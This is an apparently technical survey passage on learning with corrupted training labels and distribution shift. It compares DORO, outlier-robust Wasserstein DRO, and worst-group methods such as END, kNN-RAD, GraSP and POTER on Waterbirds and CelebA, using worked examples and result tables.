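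Nobody has proved that the algorithm finds the model with the lowest DORO risk, θ̂, or how long it would take to get close. The bounds apply only to θ̂. Zhai and colleagues acknowledged that this model is generally hard to find for neural networks. They pointed to Shen and Sanghavi's convergence proofs, but those cover only simple problems. Li and colleagues therefore regard the algorithm as a heuristic.

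Their second objection is that DORO can fail even at estimating an average. They set α = 1, so CVaR becomes the ordinary average loss and DORO becomes simple trimming. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a data point. The clean data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, centered on zero, and the outliers all lie at a single point √d from the center. In many dimensions, nearly all clean points are also about √d from the center, so distance from the center does not distinguish the outliers from the clean points.

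With d = 10,000 and ε = 10%, the outliers are 100 units from the true average, and trimming goes as follows:

1. Start from the average of all the data. The outliers pull it 10 units toward them.
2. Compute the losses. The outliers are 90 units away, so each has a loss of 8,100. Clean points have losses of about 10,100, with a standard deviation of about 140.
3. Drop the 10% of points with the highest losses. All of them are clean.
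4. Average the remaining points. The outliers now make up one ninth of them, and the estimate is about 11 units from the true average.

Trimming has made the estimate slightly worse than the plain average. Repeating these steps leaves it about 11 units off, or ε√d/(1 − ε) in general, because each round trims the full dataset again and the outliers never make up more than one ninth of the remaining points. Li and colleagues suggest that repetition may carry the estimate all the way to the outliers, but that does not happen here. The estimate would keep moving if each round deleted points permanently, as in the COMPAS experiment. After five rounds that each deleted 10% of the original data, the outliers would make up a fifth of what was left and the estimate would be about 20 units off.

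An error of 11 units is still bad. The error grows with the number of dimensions, whereas good robust estimators have an error on the order of √ε in any number of dimensions, as long as the clean data are not too spread out in any direction.

The DORO objective is lower at the wrong estimate than at the true average, so a better algorithm would not fix this problem, though Li and colleagues present it as a failure of the algorithm. After trimming, the average loss is about 9,850 at the estimate that is 11 units off and about 9,970 at the true average.

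The example does not contradict DORO's theorem, although Li and colleagues write that the algorithm misses the dimension-free error claimed in it. The theorem's bound is proportional to σ₂ₖ, which measures the size of the losses, and here the losses grow with d. The estimate's average loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible by the squared distance, about 123. With k = 1, the theorem's bound on this excess is about 6,700.

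Classifiers can run into the same problem when outliers resemble each other. Randomly flipped labels contradict the correct labels of similar images, so their loss tends to stay high. Systematic errors give similar images the same wrong label, which a model can learn. In Waterbirds, for example, the three landbird species whose names contain "tern" are labeled as waterbirds. Once a model has learned this, the loss on those images is low and DORO keeps them.

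The third objection is that DORO's theory gives weak results on standard problems, because it makes assumptions about the loss instead of the data. When estimating an average with squared distance as the loss, the theorem with k = 1 assumes that the data has a finite fourth moment, and it bounds the excess loss at order √ε. This excess loss is the squared distance from the true average, so the distance itself is at most of order ε^(1/4). Under a comparable assumption on the data, existing robust estimators achieve a distance of order ε^(3/4). With ε = 1%, these powers are about 0.32 and 0.03, a tenfold difference ignoring constants.

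This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' proof that their rates are the best possible. The proof allows any problem that meets the condition on the loss, including artificial ones like the choice between models A and B. Estimating an average has more structure, which robust estimators can use to recognize outliers that cannot be identified from the losses alone.

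## Proofs of robustness to corrupted training data and shifted test data together

Li and colleagues used robust estimators of this kind in a new method and proved that it can handle corrupted training examples and test data that differ from the clean training distribution at the same time. DRO that protects against both is literally doubly robust. In causal inference, the term instead describes estimators that combine two models and stay accurate if either one is correct.

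### Corruption before training, shift after it

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate the two problems by when they happen. Corruption happens before training. The damage is already in the data, so the learner can look for a plausible repair. Shift happens after training, when the learner can no longer respond, so the model has to be ready for the worst case. This gives two different objectives:

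corruption: min over θ of min over Q in R of the average loss under Q

shift: min over θ of max over Q in B of the average loss under Q

Here θ is the model's parameters, R is a set of distributions the data may have had before it was corrupted, and B is a set of distributions the test data may come from. The first objective is optimistic about which data to trust, so with 10,000 examples and a budget of 1%, it ignores the 100 examples with the highest loss. The second is pessimistic about the test data, so it ignores the 100 with the lowest loss. DORO puts the pessimistic step inside the optimistic one.

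The terminology makes this difference easy to miss. The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* traces the term "distributional robustness" to Peter Huber, who used it to mean protection against outliers.

The survey notes that optimistic objectives reproduce many standard robust estimators, and Blanchet and colleagues give the median as an example. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that this is only an indirect argument for calling optimism robust, because resembling good estimators doesn't show why optimism should protect against corrupted data. A theorem in Blanchet and colleagues' review partly answers the objection. It makes an assumption about what clean data look like, namely that R contains only distributions whose average barely changes when a small part is removed. Under that assumption, the optimistic estimate of an average has the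 smallest error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant.

### Wasserstein distance

CVaR and χ²-DRO reweight existing examples. Most work on double robustness instead uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. The simplest version, Wasserstein-1, is the smallest possible average distance moved.

Wasserstein DRO minimizes the worst average loss over a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance ρ of the data. If 100 data points are all at 0 on a line, moving every point to 0.1 gives a distribution at distance 0.1, and so does moving only one point to 10.

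Outliers can push the clean distribution outside this ball. If one of the 100 points is a recording error at 1,000, the observed data are 10 units away from the clean data, far more than the ball's radius of 0.1. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) proposed a distance that ignores a share ε of the data. With ε = 1%, the distance in the example falls to zero.

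### Earlier formulations and two checks

Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method meant to handle both outliers and distribution shift. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, built a ball from the distance that ignores outliers. Their method minimizes the worst average loss over distributions in this ball that also respect a limit on how spread out clean data can be. They proved that, for a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the model's average loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

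L(ρ + √(dε))

where d is the number of dimensions and L is the fastest rate at which the best model's loss changes as a data point moves. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, √(dε) is 1. No method can do better in general, but d drops to k if the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data. For linear regression with a single output, k is 1 and the term is 0.1.

This method passes the second check, since it becomes ordinary Wasserstein DRO when ε is zero and the limit on spread is removed. Li and colleagues argue that it fails the first. They prove that when ρ is zero, the objective becomes

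(1 − ε) · (average of the highest 1 − ε share of losses) + ε · (highest possible loss)

With 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, this drops the 100 examples that the model fits best, replaces them with the worst possible ones, and keeps every high-loss outlier, which is the opposite of what outlier-robust learning does.

However, this formula leaves out the limit on spread, which Nietert and colleagues include in the definition of their method and call necessary for meaningful guarantees. With this limit, their bound at ρ = 0 stays finite however extreme the outliers are. The criticism is stronger when the user knows little about the clean data. As the limit loosens, the version that Nietert and colleagues compute turns into plain CVaR over the highest 1 − ε share of losses, which gives outliers at least as much weight as ERM does.

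Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, consider three sources of error: a finite sample, small noise in every data point, and a small share of points that are entirely wrong. They want an estimate of the loss that, with high probability, is not too low, so they assume that the wrong points could have been anything, including the cases with the highest loss. When only the third source is present, this leads to the same pessimistic formula, so the method fails the first check by design. It passes the second, because without entirely wrong points it is still DRO against sampling error and noise. In tests on choosing stock portfolios, it gave a better trade-off between risk and return than the alternatives. Pessimism makes sense there, because an investor may well meet extreme cases after making the decision.

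Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) replaced the hard limit on movement with a soft penalty in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*. According to Li and colleagues, the method also uses prior knowledge to give suspect data less weight, and in experiments it did better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO and Nietert and colleagues' version. But it has no proven limit on its error, and Li and colleagues think it, too, is better suited to outliers in the test data.

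### The 2025 algorithm

Li and colleagues model training corruption and test shift separately. An adversary inspects the clean training examples and replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary ones, including mislabeled ones. The test distribution lies within Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of the clean distribution, rather than of the corrupted data. The goal is a low worst-case loss over all distributions within that distance, although the learner never sees the clean distribution. The problem reduces to outlier-robust learning when ρ is zero and to Wasserstein DRO when ε is zero.

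Their algorithm works for linear predictors, which multiply the features x by a vector of coefficients w. It starts by removing the worst case from the problem. Moving an example by a distance s changes the prediction w·x by at most s‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the loss changes by at most ζ per unit of prediction, an average movement of ρ can raise the average loss by at most ρζ‖w‖. For common losses, the worst shift reaches this limit, so

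worst-case loss = average loss on clean data + ρζ‖w‖

The problem is now ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients. For ζ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and coefficients of length 2, the penalty is 0.2.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows which examples are clean. Li and colleagues use a standard identity for convex losses, which writes the loss ℓ at a prediction z as

ℓ(z) = max over v of { v·z − ℓ*(v) }

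where ℓ* depends only on ℓ. The best v is the slope of the loss at z. With one v for each of the N examples, the average loss becomes

max over v₁, …, v_N of { w · (1/N) Σ vᵢxᵢ − (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ*(vᵢ) }

The coefficients now meet the features only in the average of vᵢxᵢ, and robust statistics has good tools for estimating an average from corrupted data. The algorithm alternates between w (the primal variables) and the v's (the dual variables):

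1. Estimate the average of vᵢxᵢ over the clean examples with a robust method, using v's extrapolated from the previous two rounds.
2. Update w to lower the objective, including the penalty, without moving far from its previous value.
3. Update each vᵢ from that example's own features and label.
4. After a number of rounds on the order of 1/√ε, return a weighted average of the w's.

Step 3 uses the raw data, including corrupted examples. This is safe because each vᵢ depends only on its own example and on w. A corrupted example can therefore spoil only its own vᵢ, so the share of bad terms in the next average does not grow. Li and colleagues prove that the w's are the same as those of an idealized algorithm that runs on clean data and makes a small error in each average.

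The robust average in step 1 works where trimming by loss failed. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, gives less weight to points far from the average in that direction, and repeats. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, the outliers could not be identified by their distance from the center, but they all lie in the same direction. The variance in that direction is about 901, compared with about 1 in any other. Along it, the outliers are 90 units from the average of all the data, while most clean points are about 10 units away.

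### The guarantee

With high probability, the worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible by at most

C · σζ√ε · ‖w*‖

where C is a constant, w* is the best vector of coefficients, and σ² limits the variance of the clean features in every direction. This is the O(√ε) error in the paper's abstract. It has four conditions:

- The predictor is linear.
- The loss is convex and has a limited slope. Logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines and absolute error all qualify.
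- The clean features have bounded covariance, which is the limit σ². The labels can follow any pattern.
- The number of examples is at least on the order of d·log(d)/ε, with a further factor for the size of the coefficients.

The error does not grow with the number of dimensions d, whereas Nietert and colleagues' general bound does. This advantage is limited, because their bound also loses its dependence on d for linear predictors with one output. The difference in sample size matters more. Their general result adds a sampling error on the order of √d · n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples, and this is still about 8.7 for 100 dimensions and a million examples. They show that this error can be much smaller for well-behaved problems.

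The bound can still be too loose to be useful. With ε = 1%, σ = ζ = 1 and ‖w*‖ = 5, it is 0.5 times an unknown constant, while a model that has learned nothing has a loss of only 0.69. At ε = 10%, the bound rises to 1.6 times that constant, and collecting more data does not lower it. For support vector machines, an extra assumption about how the features are spread removes the dependence on ‖w*‖, but the error then falls only as ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1%.

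Users must also choose ρ. Li and colleagues point out that when DRO is used only to prevent overfitting, ρ should shrink as the dataset grows. When it guards against a real shift, ρ should stay constant, because more training data does not reduce the shift.

### Why the ball does not cover a hidden minority

The guarantee does not by itself protect an unknown minority group, because a Wasserstein ball describes movements of data points, while measuring worst-group accuracy changes the proportions of the groups. In Li and colleagues' version for classification, features can move but labels cannot, so every distribution in the ball has the same share of each class as the clean data. A test set of only waterbirds on land has a single class, so it lies outside the ball at any radius.

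A shift in the backgrounds alone can fall inside the ball, but only at a large radius. Suppose each image has two features, bird and background, each +1 or −1. The classes are equally common, the bird always matches the label, and the background matches it for 95% of images. To reach a test set in which no background matches, 95% of the images have to move by 2 units, so ρ must be at least 1.9. But for any ρ above about 0.67, the best linear model under logistic loss sets both coefficients to zero and gives every image a probability of 50%. A radius large enough to change nearly all the backgrounds also allows nearly all the birds to change, and the penalty on ‖w‖ does not distinguish between the two features.

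CVaR with α = 5% covers the same minority, because it can put all the weight on the mismatched images without moving any data points. Blanchet and colleagues mention protecting subpopulations as a use of DRO that reweights examples, but Li and colleagues avoid this kind of DRO because it is sensitive to outliers. Their proof therefore relies on a type of shift that excludes the problem worst-group training is meant to solve. The robust average may also give less weight to a rare but valid group, since it singles out points that are far from the rest.

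The proofs do not cover the training of deep networks. They could in principle apply to last-layer retraining, which fits a linear predictor, but not to the earlier training that produced the features.

Experiments do not fill the gap. Li and colleagues report none in their main text. Nietert and colleagues' main experiments use synthetic linear regression data with 10% of the examples corrupted. In ten dimensions, their method kept the excess loss low as long as the assumed share of outliers was at least as large as the true share, while ordinary Wasserstein DRO did much worse. These experiments measured average loss on clean data, not the loss of any group. Bennouna and Van Parys's portfolio test has no groups.

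*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) deals with outliers in the test data. When the data are unbounded, the "highest possible loss" in the pessimistic formula can be infinite. The paper's method makes DRO against these outliers well defined and practical to compute in that case, but it does not replace a defense against wrong training labels.

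## Replacing the loss with another signal

Robust statistics can find outliers by the direction in which they lie, even when their losses are ordinary. Several practical methods for deep networks also use signals other than the loss, including the model's uncertainty, the labels of similar examples, how an example would change the model, and how far the example is from others known to be correct.

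### Uncertainty instead of error

END, the method that Oh and colleagues propose, has two stages like JTT, but it gives more weight to examples on which the first model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For two classes, the entropy of a prediction is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to one of the classes. Entropy is highest at p = 50% and falls to zero as the model becomes certain. The recorded label does not appear in the formula.

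In the earlier example, a sparrow in a forest has the wrong label "waterbird" and a duck in a forest has the right one. Suppose the model gives "landbird" a probability of 99% for the sparrow and 60% for the duck. The sparrow has the higher loss, 4.6 against 0.9, so a method that ranks by loss picks the sparrow first. The duck has the higher entropy, 0.67 against 0.06, so END picks the duck first. But if the model also gives "landbird" a probability of 99% for the duck, the two images have the same loss and the same entropy, and END misses the duck.

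Oh and colleagues support the use of entropy with a theorem in the same simplified linear setting as their result on high-loss examples. They give each example a score that is low when few of its features are typical of its true class. A cow in a desert would have a low score if most cows in the data stand on grass. For any small tolerance ε, they prove that

P(score is in the lowest ε share of the true class | entropy is in the top δ share) ≥ 1 − ε

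if δ is small enough and there are enough features. This holds for every noise rate below one half.

Entropy depends only on how far the linear model's output is from zero. Symmetric label noise shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, so it does not change which examples have outputs closest to zero, and END would select the same examples at 30% noise as at 0%. Because the selection ignores the recorded labels, the selected examples are mislabeled at the same rate as the rest of the data. Copying them therefore leaves the correct labels in the majority, as upweighting a whole group does.

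The theorem does not show that uncertain examples come from minority groups. Its score counts every feature that differs between the classes, including the ones that define them, so a low score means only that an example is atypical. A blurred photograph of a duck on a lake could have a low score. Like the result on high-loss examples, the theorem does not cover a network that is confidently wrong about a minority.

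### Getting useful uncertainty from a network

Real networks cause problems for END because they memorize wrong labels and tend to be overconfident. As a network memorizes a mislabeled example, the probability it assigns to the recorded label rises from near 0% to near 100%. Entropy is highest when that probability passes 50%, so a half-memorized mislabeled example looks like an uncertain one.

To limit memorization, Oh and colleagues train the first model with mean absolute error (MAE) instead of cross-entropy. The MAE loss is 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the recorded label's logit has magnitude 2p(1 − p) under MAE and 1 − p under cross-entropy. For an easy image with the wrong label, where p is 1%, the magnitude is about 0.02 under MAE and 0.99 under cross-entropy. Labels that strongly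 contradict the model's predictions therefore have little effect on training under MAE.

The model can ignore a minority example for the same reason and stay confidently wrong about it. Oh and colleagues counter this with a confidence penalty, which raises the loss when entropy is low. To make the uncertainty estimates more reliable, they also add random noise to the training steps and average the predictions of several saved versions of the network.

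The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the first model with MAE, the confidence penalty and noisy training steps.
2. Compute the entropy of its averaged prediction on each training example.
3. Fit a gamma distribution to the entropies and select the examples in its upper tail.
4. Add copies of these examples to the training set, 100 on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, and train a new model with ERM.

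On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with clean labels and 81.8% with 30% label noise. On CelebA, it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. Up to 30% of the examples END selected on Waterbirds at 30% noise came from the two minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

A noise-resistant loss alone improved worst-group accuracy only slightly. Oh and colleagues also trained a single model with generalized cross-entropy, which reduces the influence of wrong labels. At 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy was 66.0% on Waterbirds and 52.6% on CelebA, three or four points above ERM.

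They then removed parts of END's first stage. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent at 30% noise.

| Version of END | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| Without the confidence penalty | 57.0 | 75.7 |
| Without MAE | 45.9 | 61.8 |
| Without either | 71.6 | 61.1 |

END beat ERM on both datasets even without either part, which suggests that entropy is a useful signal in itself. But on Waterbirds, using only one of the two parts was worse than using neither, and worse than ERM. Oh and colleagues attribute the low score without the penalty to overconfidence about minority examples. END therefore needs careful tuning, and using entropy does not automatically make it resistant to noise. The penalty's strength was 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA, so a setting that works on one dataset may not suit another.

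END can also be used for regression, where it measures uncertainty by how much the saved versions of the network disagree. Oversampling high-loss examples had raised the worst-group error on Davis, a drug-binding dataset, but END lowered it from 0.860 under ERM to 0.785. The standard deviation across runs was 0.14 for ERM, so the improvement could be due to chance.

High entropy can also mean that an example is inherently ambiguous. Oh and colleagues suggest separating this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty caused by too few similar training examples, since only the second points to an underrepresented group.

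### Correcting labels by a vote of neighbors

END changes how a method finds hard examples, whereas Stromberg and colleagues keep that search as it was and correct the labels first. Their correction relies on a well-trained network placing images of the same class close together in its feature space (the values in its last hidden layer), so a mislabeled sparrow should be surrounded by images labeled "landbird".

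Their method works in four steps:

1. Pass each image through a trained network and record its features, which are 2,048 numbers.
2. Find the k other images whose features are closest.
3. Replace the image's label with the majority label of those k neighbors.
4. Run RAD or SELF on the new labels to refit the last layer.

They call the combinations kNN-RAD and kNN-SELF. The vote can be repeated, but they found that one round corrected most of the errors at 20% noise.

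The vote works because it can be wrong much less often than a single label. Suppose all of an image's neighbors belong to its true class and each has a 30% chance of carrying a flipped label. The vote is then wrong about 16% of the time with five neighbors and about 1.8% of the time with 25. In the earlier example of an error set drawn from 10,000 examples, 30% noise would make 89% of the set mislabeled. Lowering the noise to 1.8% reduces that share to about a quarter, so RAD can again find mostly real minority examples.

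More noise calls for more neighbors. Stromberg and colleagues use an existing bound on the error of nearest-neighbor classifiers to argue that the best k grows roughly in proportion to

(R* + p/(1 − 2p))²

where p is the noise rate and R* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. If the classes are perfectly separable, R* is zero, and going from 10% to 30% noise raises the best k by a factor of 36. The bound is far too loose in 2,048 dimensions to predict actual error rates, but the trend matched the experiments, in which the best k rose with every increase in noise.

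Voting over more neighbors fails when those neighbors belong to another class. In colored MNIST, each class combines five digits and forms several small clusters, some of them closer to the opposite class than to the rest of their own. Using too many neighbors or rounds there spreads wrong labels instead of removing them, so Stromberg and colleagues used a smaller k. They also advise against using the vote to correct *group* labels, because ordinary training separates classes in feature space but does nothing to separate the groups within a class.

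kNN-RAD almost eliminated RAD's collapse when it used features learned from clean labels. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was four points below its clean-label score. On CivilComments it was 78.6%, compared with 81.0% on clean labels. kNN-SELF did much better than SELF but was less stable. On CelebA at 10% noise, it averaged 73.0% with a standard deviation of 23 points across noise draws. Stromberg and colleagues attribute the variation to SELF's class balancing, which discards examples, leaving a different training set each time.

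They acknowledge that a network trained on clean labels is a strong assumption, and cite earlier work suggesting that features tend to be fairly robust to label noise. Jo and colleagues got much lower scores in their rerun, where noise affected the whole pipeline, which gives reason to doubt that robustness. The vote can correct labels only if the features separate the true classes, and a network trained on wrong labels may separate them poorly.

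### Filtering by distance from the class center

The filter that Chen and colleagues apply to JTT's error set also uses feature space. Its measure of how far an example is from the center of its recorded class is the Mahalanobis distance:

M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the example's features, μ is their average over the recorded class, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how far the class spreads in each direction. Dividing by the spread makes a given distance count for more in directions where the class varies little. A mislabeled example should lie near its true class and therefore far from the center of its recorded one.

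Chen and colleagues set the cutoff by comparing the distance with a chi-square distribution at a significance level of 0.1%. In theory, the distribution's degrees of freedom should match the number of independent dimensions in the features. They instead tuned the cutoff by trying 4, 5 and 6 degrees of freedom and keeping the value with the best worst-group accuracy on FEVER's validation set.

Flagging a valid minority example by mistake does little harm, because the example leaves the error set but stays in the training data with its ordinary weight. On FEVER, the filter did not help the worst group, but it raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%. It also raised accuracy on refuted claims that contain a negation, a group that models already handle well, from 93.8% to 96.2%. Both changes were statistically significant.

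Chen and colleagues did not test the filter with added noise, and the formula suggests that it would fail under heavy noise. They compute the center and the covariance from the recorded labels, so wrong labels affect both. Suppose a share η of a recorded class really belongs to one other class, far away in feature space. These examples pull the center toward themselves and stretch the covariance in their own direction. Along that direction, the squared distance of a mislabeled example can never exceed

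(1 − η)/η

This limit is 99 at 1% noise, 19 at 5%, 9 at 10% and 2.3 at 30%. The usual form of the test compares the squared distance with a cutoff of 18.5 to 22.5 for 4 to 6 degrees of freedom. Above roughly 5% noise, an example is therefore no longer flagged just for being in the wrong class. A robust estimate of the center and covariance might avoid this, but Chen and colleagues used the standard one. Their filter therefore suits data with few errors, like the text datasets on which they tested it.

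### Clustering gradients

The gradient of an example's loss shows how to change the model's parameters to fit that example better. GraSP, the method of Zeng and colleagues, uses these gradients to infer groups and find outliers at the same time.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for logistic regression. The model computes s = w·x + b and gives class 1 a probability of σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a label y of 0 or 1, the loss is

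ℓ = −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

The derivative of σ(s) is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to s is

−y(1 − σ(s)) + (1 − y)σ(s) = σ(s) − y

Since s changes by x when w changes and by 1 when b changes, the full gradient is

(σ(s) − y) · (x, 1)

The gradient is the model's error multiplied by the example's feature vector, which has a 1 appended for b. When the model classifies an example correctly and confidently, the error is close to zero, and so is the gradient. When the model gets it badly wrong, the gradient is almost as long as the feature vector and lies along the same line.

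An example's loss reflects only the size of the model's error, while its gradient also contains information about the example's features. Suppose each image has two features, bird and background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The model has weights of 1 for the bird and 3 for the background, so it relies mainly on the background. The table shows images with the recorded label "waterbird".

| Image | Features | Loss | Gradient |
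|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 0.02 | (−0.02, −0.02, −0.02) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 2.13 | (−0.88, 0.88, −0.88) |
| Landbird on land, mislabeled | (−1, −1) | 4.02 | (0.98, 0.98, −0.98) |
| Landbird on water, mislabeled | (−1, 1) | 0.13 | (0.12, −0.12, −0.12) |

Both the waterbird on land and the mislabeled landbird on land have a high loss, but the first numbers in their gradients have opposite signs. Training on the waterbird would make the model rely more on the bird, while training on the mislabeled landbird would make it rely less. The gradients of correctly classified waterbirds are all near zero, however varied their photographs, so the majority forms a simple, compact cluster.

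GraSP uses this structure as follows:

1. Train a model with ERM and compute the gradient for every training example.
2. Within each recorded class, subtract the average gradient and measure the angles between the results.
3. Group the gradients with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and marks examples outside them as outliers.
4. Discard the outliers and run Group DRO with the clusters as groups.

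The model in step 1 can be simpler than the final one. For Waterbirds, it was a logistic regression on features from a network trained on other images. GraSP needs no group labels, even for validation, because Zeng and colleagues choose the clustering settings by how compact and well separated the clusters are.

Zeng and colleagues expect outliers to have isolated gradients because each one would change the model in its own way. This is plausible for unusual corruptions, such as a damaged image, but less so for flipped labels. In the table, every mislabeled landbird on land has the same gradient, so these images would form their own cluster. In their contaminated version of Waterbirds, flipping 2% of labels gives about 70 landbirds on land the label "waterbird", compared with about 55 correctly labeled waterbirds on land. DBSCAN could treat the mislabeled cluster as a group, and Group DRO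 would then train the model to fit its wrong labels. Real images vary in many more ways than the two in the table, which spreads out the mislabeled images but also the minority.

Zeng and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the real groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

| Dataset | Clustering features | George | GraSP |
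|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, clean | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Artificial data, clean | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Artificial data, 5% of labels flipped | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

GraSP matched the groups best on every dataset, ahead of George, an earlier method that mainly clusters a network's features. Flipped labels did not lower GraSP's index on the artificial data. On Waterbirds, when Zeng and colleagues tuned the clustering with true group labels, contamination lowered the index from 0.81 to 0.75. But the index counts pairs of examples, so large groups dominate it, and it could stay high even if GraSP confused a small minority group with mislabeled images.

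A better match also did not guarantee a better classifier. On clean Waterbirds, GraSP reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, above ERM's 60.8% but below George's 75.2% and far below the 86.7% of Group DRO with true groups. On COMPAS, it scored 47.4%, only 0.4 points above ERM. On the artificial data with flipped labels, GraSP scored 80.0% and ERM 53.3%. The 26.7-point gap probably amounts to only four test examples out of 15.

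In the 2022 version of the paper, the average and worst-group accuracies listed for GraSP and George on contaminated Waterbirds are identical to each method's accuracies on CivilComments, which suggests a copying error. Because the Waterbirds accuracies are unreliable, the main evidence for GraSP under label noise is how well it recovers groups.

### Matching training data to trusted examples

POTER, which Jo and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts from a small reference set of examples with correct class and group labels. It weights each training example by how well it matches this set. On Waterbirds, the reference set contains the validation images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the two groups in which the background does not match the type of bird.

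The comparison uses optimal transport, the problem behind Wasserstein distance: find the cheapest way to move the weight of the training examples onto the reference examples. Moving weight from training example i to reference example j costs

c_ij = squared distance between their features, if their labels match; infinite otherwise

The infinite cost prevents matches between examples from different classes. Without it, POTER could match a waterbird on water to a landbird on water because the backgrounds look alike.

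This problem has a dual, which assigns a number f_i to each training example and g_j to each reference example. The dual makes their weighted total as large as possible while keeping f_i + g_j ≤ c_ij for every pair. At the solution,

f_i = min over j of { c_ij − g_j }

So f_i is low when a training example is close to a reference example, after an adjustment g_j for how much other training data competes for the same reference example. It also measures how much the total cost would rise if example i had more weight. POTER turns these numbers into training weights:

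w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(−f_k/τ)

A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. POTER then trains one network using ERM with these weights. Jo and colleagues solve a slightly smoothed version of the transport problem in seconds, even on their largest dataset.

In the two-feature example, a single rule can reduce the weight of both easy majority examples and mislabeled ones. For the recorded label "waterbird", every reference image has the features (1, −1), which represent a waterbird on land. With τ = 2, the relative weights are as follows.

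| Image recorded as "waterbird" | Cost | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on land, mislabeled | 4 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water, mislabeled | 8 | 0.02 |

This works only if the features represent the bird about as strongly as the background. If the bird feature were half as large, the cost for the mislabeled landbird on land would be 1 instead of 4, and its weight would rise to 0.61, well above that of a correctly labeled waterbird on water. Jo and colleagues take their features from a network trained on ImageNet, not on the noisy labels, so label noise cannot distort the distances. In a plot of those features, mislabeled landbirds lie far from the waterbird-on-land reference images.

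On clean Waterbirds, POTER gave waterbirds on land about 10 times the average weight and landbirds on water about 6 times. Together, these groups received about 36% of the total weight, though they make up 5% of the images. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird on a background that mixes land and water got more weight than one on open water, because the mixed background is less useful as a shortcut.

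POTER's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% with clean labels to 85.3% with 30% label noise on Waterbirds, and from 90.4% to 78.2% on CelebA. With no added noise, it reached 72.5% on the version of colored MNIST that has 25% label noise built in, and 71.0% on CivilComments. Jo and colleagues proved that their formula gives the unique solution to the weighting problem they set, but they do not guarantee the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

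### Scores under symmetric noise

The methods are comparable only when the label noise enters at the same point in training. The second column of the next table shows which labels the network's features were trained on before or during the final fit. For POTER, "noisy" describes the final network, but the features used to compute its weights come from ImageNet. All scores are worst-group accuracy in percent.

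| Method | Training labels for the network | Waterbirds 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-RAD | clean | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| kNN-SELF | clean | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| kNN-RAD, rerun | noisy | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| END | noisy | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
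| POTER | noisy | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Stromberg and colleagues report that kNN-RAD beats END at every noise level, but they took END's scores from experiments in which noise affected the whole pipeline. When noise affects the whole pipeline for both methods, END does better than kNN-RAD on Waterbirds at every noise level from 10% up, by almost 13 points at 30%. On CelebA, the two are about equal at 10% noise, and END is ahead at higher levels.

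Jo and colleagues left END out of their main comparison under noise, and criticized it for weaker results on clean data and for training two full networks. POTER does lead by about 8 points on both datasets with clean labels, but its lead shrinks as noise increases. At 30% noise, the lead is 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, which is too little to rank the methods because the scores come from different teams with different training settings.

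### The clean data each method needs

| Method | Group labels | Clean class labels |
|---|---|---|
| END | for tuning, on validation data | not stated for validation data |
| kNN-RAD, kNN-SELF | for tuning, on validation data | for the network's features and for tuning |
| Outlier-Aware Training (Chen and colleagues' filter) | for tuning, on validation data | none beyond the original datasets |
| GraSP | none | none |
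| POTER | for the weights, on validation data | for the weights, on validation data |

GraSP has the fewest requirements but also the weakest evidence under label noise. The group labels for the filter are easy to get for text, because software can find negation words in a sentence, but labeling images usually requires someone to inspect each one.

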